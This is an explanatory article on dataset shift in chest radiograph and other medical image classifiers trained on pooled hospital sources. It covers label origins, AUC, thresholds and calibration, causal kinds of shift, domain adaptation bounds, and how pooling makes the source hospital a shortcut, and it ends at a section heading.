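# Dataset shift and the reliability of medical image classifiers trained on pooled clinical sources

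## Medical image classifiers, pooled data and the measures of performance

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest radiograph, and returns a score for each disease it covers. To train one, developers feed a neural network thousands of images with recorded answers and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores agree with those answers. An image's source is the hospital, department, scanner fleet or public collection it comes from. Developers often merge images from two or more sources to train a single classifier, which is called pooled training.

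A hospital considering such a classifier has to judge how it will perform on local patients, mostly from tests run elsewhere. The hospital's scanners, mix of diseases and diagnostic habits may all differ from those behind the training images. This kind of difference between the training data and the data a classifier is used on is called dataset shift. Much of the research concerns chest radiographs, because they are the most common imaging examination in the world and several hospitals have released very large collections of them.

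### From image to score

A digital radiograph is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network slides filters a few pixels wide across that grid, and each filter responds strongly wherever the image resembles a certain pattern. Early layers respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each list with a weighted mix of all the others, using weights computed from the content of the patches. This operation, called attention, allows the transformer to relate opposite corners of an image from the first layer on.

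Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained one network of each type. Their convolutional network, DenseNet-121, reduces a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 positions with 1,024 feature values at each. It averages every feature over the grid and adds up the averages, each multiplied by a weight:

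*z* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*a*₁₀₂₄

Here *a*₁ is the average of the first feature, *w*₁ its weight for the given finding, and *b* a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1. The network repeats this last step for each of 14 findings, with different weights. Their transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts the same radiograph into 400 patches and computes its scores from one extra list of numbers that collects information from all of them.

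Both networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they started with useful features rather than random weights. A network's backbone computes features, and its head, the final layer, weighs them to make a prediction. A developer can freeze the backbone and train only the head, which for this DenseNet-121 means adjusting 14,350 of its several million parameters. The head can then use only the features the backbone already extracts. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts all the parameters, so the features adapt to radiographs and to anything else in the training images that helps predict the labels. Chapagai and colleagues trained the head alone for two passes through the data, then the whole network for twelve.

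### Where the images and labels come from

Five public collections of chest radiographs recur throughout the research. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) drew on the archive of the US National Institutes of Health, and ChestX-ray14 soon extended its list of diseases from eight to 14. Three larger collections followed in 2019. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains radiographs from Stanford. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) covers emergency-department patients in Boston, and *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) covers a hospital in Alicante. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022), from two hospitals in Hanoi, is the smallest of the five and the only one labeled entirely by radiologists.

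| Collection | Images | Hospital | Origin of the labels | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Software that reads reports | Wang and colleagues |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Stanford Hospital, California | Software; radiologists for small validation and test sets | Irvin and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Two programs that read reports | Johnson and colleagues |
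| PadChest | 160,868 | San Juan Hospital, Alicante | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest | Bustos and colleagues |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | Hospital 108 and Hanoi Medical University Hospital | Radiologists who read the images | Nguyen and colleagues |

Most of these labels come from the text of radiologists' reports, and nobody looked at the images again to produce them. Software by Irvin and colleagues finds every phrase that names a finding, uses the surrounding words to mark each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label. Uncertain labels are common. For consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, 12.8% of studies in the training set are labelled uncertain and only 6.8% positive. Each developer has to decide how to handle the uncertain studies.

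Negation also causes labelling errors. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report on a feverish patient whose doctors asked about pneumonia. The radiologist reported none, but the label is positive for pneumonia.

Such software can also lose accuracy when it is used on another hospital's reports. A common measure of its accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true instances that the software detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Irvin and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.817 for hedged mentions of pneumonia in Stanford reports. Johnson and colleagues ran the Stanford software on Boston reports and measured 0.473. The size of this drop is a rough estimate, because different radiologists marked the two sets of reports and the Boston set had only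 62 hedged mentions. The software's F1 on the Boston reports was 0.956 for the easier task of detecting whether a report mentions pneumonia at all.

A report can also be right about the patient but a poor guide to what the image shows. Bustos and colleagues point out that a diagnosis of pneumonia rests on laboratory tests, symptoms and clinical judgement as well as on the radiograph, which is why PadChest records visible findings separately from diagnoses. The CheXpert test set allows a direct comparison of image labels and report labels because, according to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), five radiologists labelled its images without seeing the reports, and another radiologist labelled the reports without seeing the images. In ChestX-ray14, the classes themselves are unclear. A radiologist who relabelled some of its images for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) found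 that the original paper had not explicitly defined its classes, and that some were too ambiguous for any relabelling to be a fair check of the original labels.

Three radiologists independently labeled each VinDr-CXR test image without clinical information, and two radiologists with more experience then resolved any disagreements. These labels reflect what experts can see in the image, whereas labels mined from reports reflect how software interpreted the text of one radiologist, who may have known the patient's history. The two kinds of label can therefore differ for the same image even if nobody made a mistake.

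### Why developers pool sources

Some findings are too rare for one hospital to supply enough examples. Only 227 of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 are labelled hernia. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used images from PadChest, collected in Alicante, and CheXpert, collected at Stanford. Pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, is present in 0.31% of its PadChest images and 9.25% of its CheXpert images, or roughly 300 images in the first set and nearly 18,000 in the second. A developer in Alicante would therefore gain a great deal from Stanford's data.

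Developers also pool data for variety, hoping that a network trained on emergency patients and outpatients, and on images from many manufacturers' machines, will perform better at a new hospital. Compton and colleagues describe adding labelled data from other sources as a commonly suggested remedy for poor performance at new sites. However, the same gap in pneumothorax rates makes the source of an image a clue to its label. A study of pneumonia detection in three hospital systems brought this hazard to wide attention.

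Pooling image collections also means merging their label definitions, which researchers do in different ways. To align four collections, Rafferty and Rajan combined the ChestX-ray14 labels "mass" and "nodule", matched them to CheXpert's "lung lesion", and called the result "lung cancer". They dropped "infiltration" as too broad. Chapagai and colleagues kept "infiltration" and called the combined class of masses and nodules "lesion". Two classifiers built from the same public collections may therefore predict somewhat different categories.

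### Testing on patients the network has not seen

Developers divide their images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that they hold back to the end. They have to divide by patient. ChestX-ray14 contains 30,805 patients, with between three and four images each on average, so a random division of images would put some patients in both the training and test sets. The network could then score well by matching a familiar ribcage or pacemaker to a label from training. Chapagai and colleagues kept 6,161 patients entirely out of training. VinDr-CXR has no patient identifiers, so *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* uses the division the dataset's makers supplied and does not take a validation set from it.

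Internal testing uses unseen images from the sources a classifier was trained on, while external testing uses images from other sources. Images from the same hospital can therefore be an external test for one classifier and an internal test for another. When Compton and colleagues train on MIMIC-CXR and test on PadChest, the test is external. Once they add PadChest to the training pool, a test on its held-out images is internal, and a good result is not direct evidence of how the classifier would perform at a hospital outside the pool.

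Data used to pretrain a classifier's backbone also count as training data. CheXzero, a model examined in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, learned from MIMIC-CXR radiographs and the accompanying text without disease labels. A developer who adds a new head to that backbone cannot treat MIMIC-CXR as an external source, even if none of its images were used to train the head.

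### The measures of performance

Suppose a classifier for one disease was trained on images from Hospital A, and a tester runs it on 1,000 new patients there and 1,000 patients at Hospital B. In this invented example, 100 patients in each group have the disease.

| Score | A: diseased | A: healthy | B: diseased | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
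| 0.3 to 0.5 | 15 | 210 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 | 600 | 15 | 210 |
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 600 |

The developer turns scores into decisions by setting an operating threshold, the score above which the classifier calls a case positive. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, chosen on Hospital A's validation images. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier calls positive, which at Hospital A is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls negative, which is 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct, which is 80 of 170, or 47%. Real classifiers can have lower values. The DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues had a positive predictive value of 36% at its home hospital.

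Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had it and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the classifier would make 8 correct positive calls and 99 false ones, and the value would fall to about 7%.

The AUC (area under the curve), also written AUROC, does not depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Hospital A has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Each pair counts as 1 if the diseased patient scores higher and as half if both patients are in the same row of the table. The total is 80,975, so the AUC is 80,975 / 90,000, or 0.90.

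At Hospital B every count has moved down by one row. The order of the patients is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.90. But at the threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds only 20 diseased patients and misses 80. A threshold of 0.3 would restore the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity of Hospital A, but Hospital B would have to collect local images with reliable labels to discover this.

Real classifiers fail in this way. When Chapagai and colleagues applied their DenseNet-121 from the NIH to Stanford data, it still ranked cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUC of 0.83. But its sensitivity at the old threshold fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it detected only one of 121 cases. A classifier can also call too many images positive. Rafferty and Rajan applied a network trained on ChestX-ray14 to MIMIC-CXR without changing its thresholds. Averaged over the findings, sensitivity was 0.999 and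 specificity was 0.001, so the network called almost every image positive for almost every finding. It also ranked images poorly, with an AUC of 0.664, so a new threshold could have corrected only part of the problem.

Errors in the labels also affect the AUC. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.829 on the NIH collection and 0.893 on VinDr-CXR, from Hanoi, across the ten findings that the two collections share. They consider the rise consistent with VinDr-CXR's cleaner consensus labels. A higher AUC at a new hospital may therefore reflect more accurate labels as much as better classification.

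A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the frequency of disease, so that about 60% of patients who score about 0.6 have the disease. At Hospital A, 43% of patients who score between 0.5 and 0.7 have the disease, as do only 7% of those between 0.3 and 0.5, so the scores overstate the risk. At Hospital B the figures are 67% and 43%, and both fall within their score ranges. Hospital B therefore has the better calibrated scores, although the threshold of 0.5 fails there. The threshold works well at Hospital A only because the scores there are too high.

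Averages over hospitals can hide these problems. Across the 2,000 invented patients, the classifier has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.87 on the merged list. Compton and colleagues therefore split the test patients into groups by source and label and report the lowest accuracy of any group, the worst-group accuracy. In the table, the group accuracies are 80% and 90% for Hospital A and 20% and 99% for Hospital B, so the worst-group accuracy is 20%. Compton and colleagues' own classifiers had a median worst-group accuracy of 36% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and 16% for pneumonia. A low worst-group accuracy can result from poor ranking or a poorly chosen threshold, and the figure alone does not distinguish between them. In the invented example, setting Hospital B's threshold to 0.3 would raise the worst-group accuracy to 80%.

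## What dataset shift is and the kinds of it

Dataset shift is a difference between the joint distribution of images and labels in training and the joint distribution in use. The joint distribution, P(*x*, *y*), gives the probability of every combination of an image *x* and a label *y*, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Niu, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) define "domain shift" the same way in *A Survey on Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis*.

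Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*∣*x*) P(*x*)

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*∣*y*) P(*y*)

In the first equation, P(*x*) is the distribution of images, and P(*y*∣*x*) is the probability of a label given the image, which is what a classifier estimates. In the second equation, P(*y*) describes how common the disease is, and P(*x*∣*y*) describes the images of patients with and without it. Both equations always hold, but a change at a hospital may alter one factor and not the other. A developer can carry over the unchanged factor from the training data. Which factor stays the same depends on the causal relationship between the images and the labels.

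### Whether the disease causes the image

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) give the standard account in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. In their causal diagrams, an arrow from a cause A to its effect B means that forcing A to take a different value would change the probability of B, with everything else held constant. They also assume that the way a cause varies gives no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect, so either can change while the other stays the same.

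One suggested way to tell whether the image causes the label is to imagine that someone edits the image digitally before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label. For example, a dermatologist who marks a photographed skin lesion as "suspicious" might decide otherwise after such an edit. A biopsy result for the same lesion would not change, because the pathologist examines tissue. In that case the disease causes the image, and the classifier has to infer the cause from its effect.

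Suppose a hospital opens a respiratory clinic, and more of its patients now have pneumonia. If the labels record the disease itself, pneumonia looks the same as before, so P(*x*∣*y*) stays fixed. But P(*y*∣*x*) changes, because an ambiguous shadow is now more likely to be pneumonia, and the classifier's scores need adjusting. If the labels instead record a radiologist's reading by fixed criteria, the same shadow gets the same label no matter how many patients have pneumonia, so P(*y*∣*x*) stays fixed and the scores need no adjustment.

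The causal direction also affects how useful unlabelled images are. Adding more of them improves the estimate of P(*x*), which can help to estimate P(*y*∣*x*) when the disease causes the image. Castro and colleagues argue that when the image causes the label, P(*x*) holds no information about how people label, so adding unlabelled images should help little. They knew of no systematic test of this prediction in medical imaging.

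Labels taken from radiology reports do not fit either pattern well, because the radiologist may have relied on more than the image. Castro and colleagues accept that such cases may have no single correct diagram, and they ask developers to state which diagram they assume.

### Five kinds of shift

Their diagrams include a third variable, *z*, for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly and of which the image, *x*, is an imperfect measurement. If the image causes the label, *y*, the chain is *z* → *x* → *y*, and the joint distribution is P(*z*) P(*x*∣*z*) P(*y*∣*x*). If the disease recorded by the label causes the image, the chain is *y* → *z* → *x*, and the joint distribution is P(*y*) P(*z*∣*y*) P(*x*∣*z*). Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

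| Shift | Chain | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | *z* → *x* → *y* | P(*z*), the anatomy of the patients | P(*x*∣*z*) and P(*y*∣*x*) | Older patients |
| Annotation | *z* → *x* → *y* | P(*y*∣*x*), the label an image gets | P(*z*) and P(*x*∣*z*) | Trainees label in place of senior radiologists |
| Prevalence | *y* → *z* → *x* | P(*y*), how common the disease is | P(*z*∣*y*) and P(*x*∣*z*) | Screening in place of emergency care |
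| Manifestation | *y* → *z* → *x* | P(*z*∣*y*), what the disease does to the body | P(*y*) and P(*x*∣*z*) | Patients arrive at a later stage |
| Acquisition | Either | P(*x*∣*z*), how anatomy becomes an image | The other two factors of the chain | A new scanner |

Each kind of shift calls for a different remedy. Population shift is the mildest, since a good estimate of P(*y*∣*x*) remains valid if the training images cover the new patients. A classifier trained only on adults may not be reliable for children. For acquisition shift, developers resample images to a common resolution, standardise their brightness, or train networks to ignore differences between scanners. Annotation shift may require people to label images again. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease differs.

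Other authors use different names. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, group new scanners and new patient demographics as "covariate shift". They use "label shift" to mean a change in prevalence, while Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, use it for variation in experts' annotations. Definitions of prevalence shift also conflict. Roschewitz and colleagues write that it leaves P(*y*∣*x*) unchanged, whereas for Castro and colleagues it leaves P(*x*∣*y*) unchanged. However, Roschewitz and colleagues simulate prevalence shift by drawing test images according to their labels, which holds P(*x*∣*y*) fixed and so follows the definition of Castro and colleagues.

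### What a change in prevalence does to a positive result

A hypothetical pneumonia classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is run on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. At the first, 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, and at the second, 1.2% do. These are the rates for Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH, respectively, in the study of three hospital systems.

| | Prevalence 34.2% | Prevalence 1.2% |
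|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 342 | 12 |
| Correct positive calls | 308 | 11 |
| Healthy patients | 658 | 988 |
| False positive calls | 66 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 308 / 374 = 82% | 11 / 110 = 10% |

A positive call is probably right at the first hospital but probably wrong at the second. At both hospitals, a positive call multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. The odds rise from 0.52 to 4.7 at the first hospital and from 0.012 to 0.11 at the second, so the difference comes entirely from the odds before the test.

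The AUC is the same at both hospitals. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't depend on how many patients are diseased as long as P(*x*∣*y*) stays fixed. A classifier could therefore have an excellent external AUC even if nine in ten of its alarms at a hospital are false. In practice, P(*x*∣*y*) usually changes at least slightly. A hospital with more pneumonia may also see more advanced pneumonia, which is easier to recognise, so manifestation shift can accompany prevalence shift.

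A known change in prevalence is easy to correct. If the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, the developer converts each score to odds, multiplies it by the ratio of the new hospital's prior odds to the old one's, here 0.012 / 0.52, and converts the result back to a probability. A score of 0.82 becomes about 0.10. The correction keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

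If nobody knows the new prevalence, the developer can estimate it from the classifier's own output. If π is the prevalence and *q* is the share of positive calls, then *q* = 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π), which gives π = (*q* − 0.10) / 0.80. At the second hospital *q* is 0.1096, and the formula returns the correct 1.2%. But if the second hospital's scanner also raises the rate of false alarms from 10% to 20%, *q* rises to 0.208 and the formula returns nearly 14%, more than eleven times the true figure. The developer would then lower the scores far too little. A score of 0.82 would become about 0.58, instead of the 0.10 that the true prevalence gives. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in the images can alter a classifier's output in much the same way as a change in prevalence, and that the wrong correction can make the classifier worse.

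### Research on annotation shift

Annotation shift is harder to identify because testers also use the label to measure performance. Castro and colleagues define it as a change in P(*y*∣*x*). In a Delft thesis, *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, Ianatchkova (2026) objects that P(*y*∣*x*) can change even when everyone labels as before. For example, the same disease can look different on an unfamiliar scanner, so similar images can represent different states of disease at the two hospitals. Ianatchkova separates the patient's true state from the assigned label and defines annotation shift as a change in P(label∣true state). This definition isolates the labelling, but the true state is usually unknown, so a hospital would need biopsies, follow-up or an expert panel to measure the shift directly.

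In the thesis, Ianatchkova looks for indirect signs in hip radiographs that experts had graded for osteoarthritis, with higher grades for more severe disease. Version A of the data counted grade 2 and above as positive, and version B used the same images but counted grade 1 and above. Ianatchkova trained a network on each version and tested it on both. Each score is the share of predictions above the label minus the share below it. Network A scored +0.12 on version A. Its score fell to −0.02 on version B because it missed the milder cases that B counts as positive. Network B scored +0.18 on version A, where it called too many hips positive.

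When Ianatchkova changed the case mix instead, by removing 80% of the grade 0 hips, the errors were small and similar in both directions. Blurring the images and reducing their contrast did not produce opposite errors either. Opposite errors are therefore a plausible sign that one site labels more liberally. The sign was weak even with identical images and a large, deliberate change in the labelling rule. It would also miss labelling differences that have no direction, such as one site being more careless.

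Some research uses "annotation shift" to mean a change in how tightly lesions are cropped. In *Mitigating annotation shift in cancer classification using single image generative models*, Buetas Arcas, Osuala and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify mammogram patches as healthy tissue, benign lesions or malignant lesions. They cropped each lesion in three ways: tightly, at double the height and width, and at triple. The AUC for malignant lesions was 0.948 when training and test patches were both tight. It fell to 0.709 when they trained on tight patches and tested on triple-sized ones, and to 0.677 when they did the reverse. Training on all three sizes gave 0.901 on a mixture of them.

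The drop is large, but the diagnoses came from biopsies and stayed the same. The network received a different amount of surrounding tissue. In Castro and colleagues' terms, this is closer to acquisition shift, since the same anatomy produced a different input. The experiment shows how much a classifier can depend on the way someone outlines a lesion, but it does not measure the effect of doctors disagreeing about which lesions are cancer.

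It is still unclear whether differences in labels matter more than differences in images. Cohen and colleagues compared collections of chest radiographs and concluded that shift in the labels harmed generalisation much more than shift in the images (cited by Garrucho and colleagues). Ianatchkova replies that testing models across hospitals cannot by itself separate the effects of labelling from those of prevalence and image acquisition. Labelling can also vary within a dataset. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes datasets in which different groups of patients are diagnosed by different criteria, and Languer (2024), in *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale*, notes that even one person's annotations can drift over time.

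### Overfitting, chance and selection

Poor results at a new hospital can come from overfitting as well as dataset shift. A classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images. It then performs worse on unseen images from the same source than on the training images, and training on more images from that source usually narrows the gap. Dataset shift appears as a gap in performance between sources. A classifier can pass every internal test, which rules out simple memorisation, and still fail elsewhere. Languer describes models that match human experts on one study but produce no plausible predictions on another, because of differences in the images that people may not see.

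Chance can also make a classifier's sensitivity appear to change. If the sensitivity is 0.80 and a test includes 100 diseased patients, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Even without shift, most such tests will give a figure between 72% and 88%. With 12 diseased patients, as in the low-prevalence hospital above, the standard error is nearly 12 points, and a result of 60% would prove little. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues' classifier found only one of 121 edema cases, which is far below the range expected from chance. At its old sensitivity, it would have found about 51, give or take five or six.

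A larger test set reduces sampling error but not bias in how patients enter the data. Castro and colleagues treat this selection bias separately from shift, because the patients all come from one population and the difference arises from which of them enter the dataset. Purely random selection causes no bias. If staff discard blurred scans, the result resembles acquisition shift, and if the data include only admitted patients, it resembles prevalence shift. Biopsied skin lesions are also a selected group, since doctors biopsy only lesions that already look suspicious. When both the image and the diagnosis influence selection, the dataset can contain a correlation between them that does not exist in the population.

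### A limit on the error at a new hospital

Theorists have tried to say how badly a classifier can do after a shift. The best-known result, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) traces to Ben-David and colleagues, applies to classifiers that answer yes or no:

error at the new site ≤ error at the training site + *D* + *λ*

The divergence *D* measures how much the two sets of images differ for a given class of classifiers, such as all networks of one design. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate at each site, and *D* is the largest difference between the two rates that any pair can produce. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) gives the exact formula, which defines the divergence as twice this quantity and halves it in the bound. The term *λ* is the sum of the errors at the two sites for the best joint classifier, the one that makes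 this sum smallest.

The proof starts at the new site, where a classifier can be wrong about an image only if it disagrees with the best joint classifier or the best joint classifier is also wrong. The rate at which the two disagree is at most *D* higher there than at the training site. At the training site, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and *D* gives the bound. With a training-site error of 0.10, a *D* of 0.15 and a *λ* of 0.08, the error at the new site is at most 0.33.

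The actual error may also be far lower, since the bound is only an upper limit, and one that is often too high to be useful. *D* depends on the worst pair of classifiers in the family, regardless of how the hospital's own classifier behaves. If the family is rich enough to tell the two sites apart perfectly, it can include a pair that agrees on every training image and disagrees on every new one. *D* is then 1, so the bound is at least 100% and places no real limit on the error.

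A hospital also cannot calculate *λ* without labelled images of its own. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that researchers often assume *λ* to be tiny. Annotation shift makes that assumption unsafe. Suppose two hospitals have identical images but label 15% of them differently. *D* is zero, but any classifier must be wrong at one of the hospitals on each of those images, so *λ* is at least 0.15. Attempts to reduce *D* can also raise *λ*. The same paper cites a finding that features trained to look alike across two sites had a much higher joint error than features from an ordinary pretrained network. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) derives a bound without *λ*, but the term that replaces it compares the labelling rules of the two sites, so a hospital still has to know how the labels differ.

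Finally, the bound concerns the overall error rate, which is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects a rare disease. At a prevalence of 1.2%, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an error rate of only 1.2%.

### Cases that strain the definitions

One hospital may have sicker patients than another and also label more liberally. Suppose 10% of patients at Hospital A clearly have the disease and another 10% are borderline, and its radiologists label only the clear cases as positive. At Hospital B, 20% are clear cases and 15% are borderline, and its radiologists label both as positive. Hospital A then labels 10% of its patients positive and Hospital B labels 35%. Applying A's rule to B's patients would give 20%, so 10 points of the difference come from the patients and 15 from the rule. We can't work out this split from the label counts alone. If the hospitals swapped rules,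 both would report 20% and appear identical.

This case needs both the true disease, which causes the image, and the label, which the image causes. A single *y* cannot represent both, so Ianatchkova's separation of the two is useful here. Combining the looser grading rule with the changed case mix in the hip radiographs produced errors of −0.24 in one direction and +0.09 in the other. The errors still had opposite signs, but in Ianatchkova's simulations a strong change in prevalence could hide a small change in the grading rule or be mistaken for one. To separate the two changes with confidence, a hospital should have one group of readers relabel a sample from both sites.

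Performance can also improve after a shift. Suppose that 15% of the positive labels and 5% of the negative labels at the training hospital are wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores. The measured AUC is then only 80% as far from 0.5 as the true AUC (1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.80), so a classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.82. At a new hospital with perfect labels and otherwise similar patients, its measured AUC would be 0.90, and the apparent gain would come entirely from annotation shift. The rise that Chapagai and colleagues saw on VinDr-CXR may be partly of this kind. Real labelling errors cluster in borderline images, so the formula is only a rough guide, but the example shows that a steady or rising AUC does not prove that the data are the same.

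The last case is a scanner that a hospital uses for only one ward. Suppose a portable machine serves intensive care, where pneumonia is common, and a fixed machine serves everyone else. If the training images and the future patients both come from this arrangement, the joint distribution is the same and there is no dataset shift. A classifier that gives higher pneumonia scores to images from the portable machine will do well in internal tests. The shift begins when the hospital moves that machine to an outpatient clinic, because it still produces images in the same way but no longer scans the sickest patients.

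Castro and colleagues describe a related problem in prostate imaging. A research dataset contains mostly young men scanned with a strong magnet, while the clinic will use weaker magnets on older men. Acquisition and population shift together, and a model may learn that image quality predicts cancer. Analysing the old images alone cannot separate the scanner's effect from the patients', because neither group was scanned on the other machine. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues more generally that every method for correcting bias relies on assumptions about what causes what. In the ward example, the hospital could replace some of those assumptions with data by imaging some patients on both machines.

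## How pooling hospitals ties the diagnosis to the source

Pooled training can make the hospital itself a clue to the diagnosis, much like the portable machine in the intensive-care example. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Hospitals differ in many ways that could create shortcuts. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists differences in scanners, protocols, compression, preprocessing, patients and labelling.

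A shortcut can also arise within one source. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which shows up clearly on a radiograph. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an NIH-trained DenseNet-121 whose AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The lower figure is for the patients who most need a diagnosis.

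### Why training rewards knowledge of the source

The standard study of this problem in pooled data is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They merged 42,396 radiographs from Mount Sinai with the NIH's ChestX-ray14. The pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% in the earlier prevalence example come from these two sets.

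To see what a network gains from knowing the hospital, divide each image *x* into findings *f*, which are what the disease does to the lungs, and marks, which are traces of the source *s*. Suppose that the marks reveal the source, that pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, and that the marks have no connection with pneumonia among images from one hospital. Write *y* = 1 for pneumonia, π*ₛ* for its prevalence at source *s*, and logit *p* for log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Bayes' theorem then gives

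logit P(*y* = 1∣*x*, *s*) = log [P(*f*∣*y* = 1) / P(*f*∣*y* = 0)] + logit π*ₛ*

The findings term, log [P(*f*∣*y* = 1) / P(*f*∣*y* = 0)], is the log likelihood ratio. It measures how much more common these findings are with pneumonia than without it, and it is the same at both hospitals. The source term, logit π*ₛ*, depends only on where the image comes from. It is −0.65 for Mount Sinai and −4.41 for the NIH, a gap of about 3.75, so the odds of pneumonia before anyone examines the lungs are about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai.

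A radiograph with findings that are five times as common with pneumonia as without it has a 72% probability of pneumonia if it comes from Mount Sinai and a 6% probability if it comes from the NIH. A nearly clear radiograph from Mount Sinai, with findings that are five times as common without pneumonia as with it, has a 9% probability. The best possible score on the pooled data therefore ranks the nearly clear Mount Sinai image above the suspicious NIH image.

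Training pushes a network towards scores that reflect the prevalence at each hospital. Zech and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded label. The average loss is lowest when every score equals the true probability given the image. By a rough calculation from the study's counts, giving every image the pooled prevalence of 10.3% produces an average loss of 0.331. Giving each image the prevalence at its own hospital reduces the loss to 0.224, about a third lower, without using any information from the lungs.

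A network can do this with a single feature. In a DenseNet-121, the weighted sum *z* is the logit of the score, so a feature that equals 1 on Mount Sinai images and 0 on NIH images, with a weight of 3.75, would produce the whole difference in the source term.

The same algebra applies to other shortcuts if *s* stands for any group that the image reveals, such as patients with a drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes shortcut learning as a consequence of large differences in prevalence between groups. It adds that modern pretrained image encoders do not solve the problem, although they need fewer training images and usually perform better.

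### What happens to the source term at a new hospital

The source term makes the scores more accurate at Mount Sinai and the NIH. The network never learned the prevalence at a third hospital, so the term there is arbitrary and depends on which training images the new ones happen to resemble. Indiana University's hospitals, the external test in the study, had a pneumonia rate of 1.0%. If their radiographs resembled Mount Sinai's, the network would overstate the odds of pneumonia about fiftyfold.

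If every image from a hospital gets the same wrong source term, the AUC there stays the same and only the scores and thresholds are wrong, as at the invented Hospital B. The ranking gets worse when the term varies from image to image.

Suppose the findings alone would give an AUC of 0.80 at a new hospital, where half the images resemble Mount Sinai's and half resemble the NIH's, regardless of disease. In half of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, both patients have the same source term, and the classifier still ranks 80% of these pairs correctly. In a quarter of the pairs, the diseased patient's source term is higher by 3.75, and that patient almost always ranks first. In the remaining quarter, the healthy patient's source term is higher by 3.75, and the diseased patient ranks first only about 8% of the time, assuming that the log likelihood ratios are normally distributed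 with equal variance. The overall AUC falls to 0.67.

The term can also raise the AUC at a new hospital. If portable scans there resemble Mount Sinai's, and the sickest patients get portable scans, the extra 3.75 will mostly go to patients with pneumonia.

### How well the source alone can rank patients

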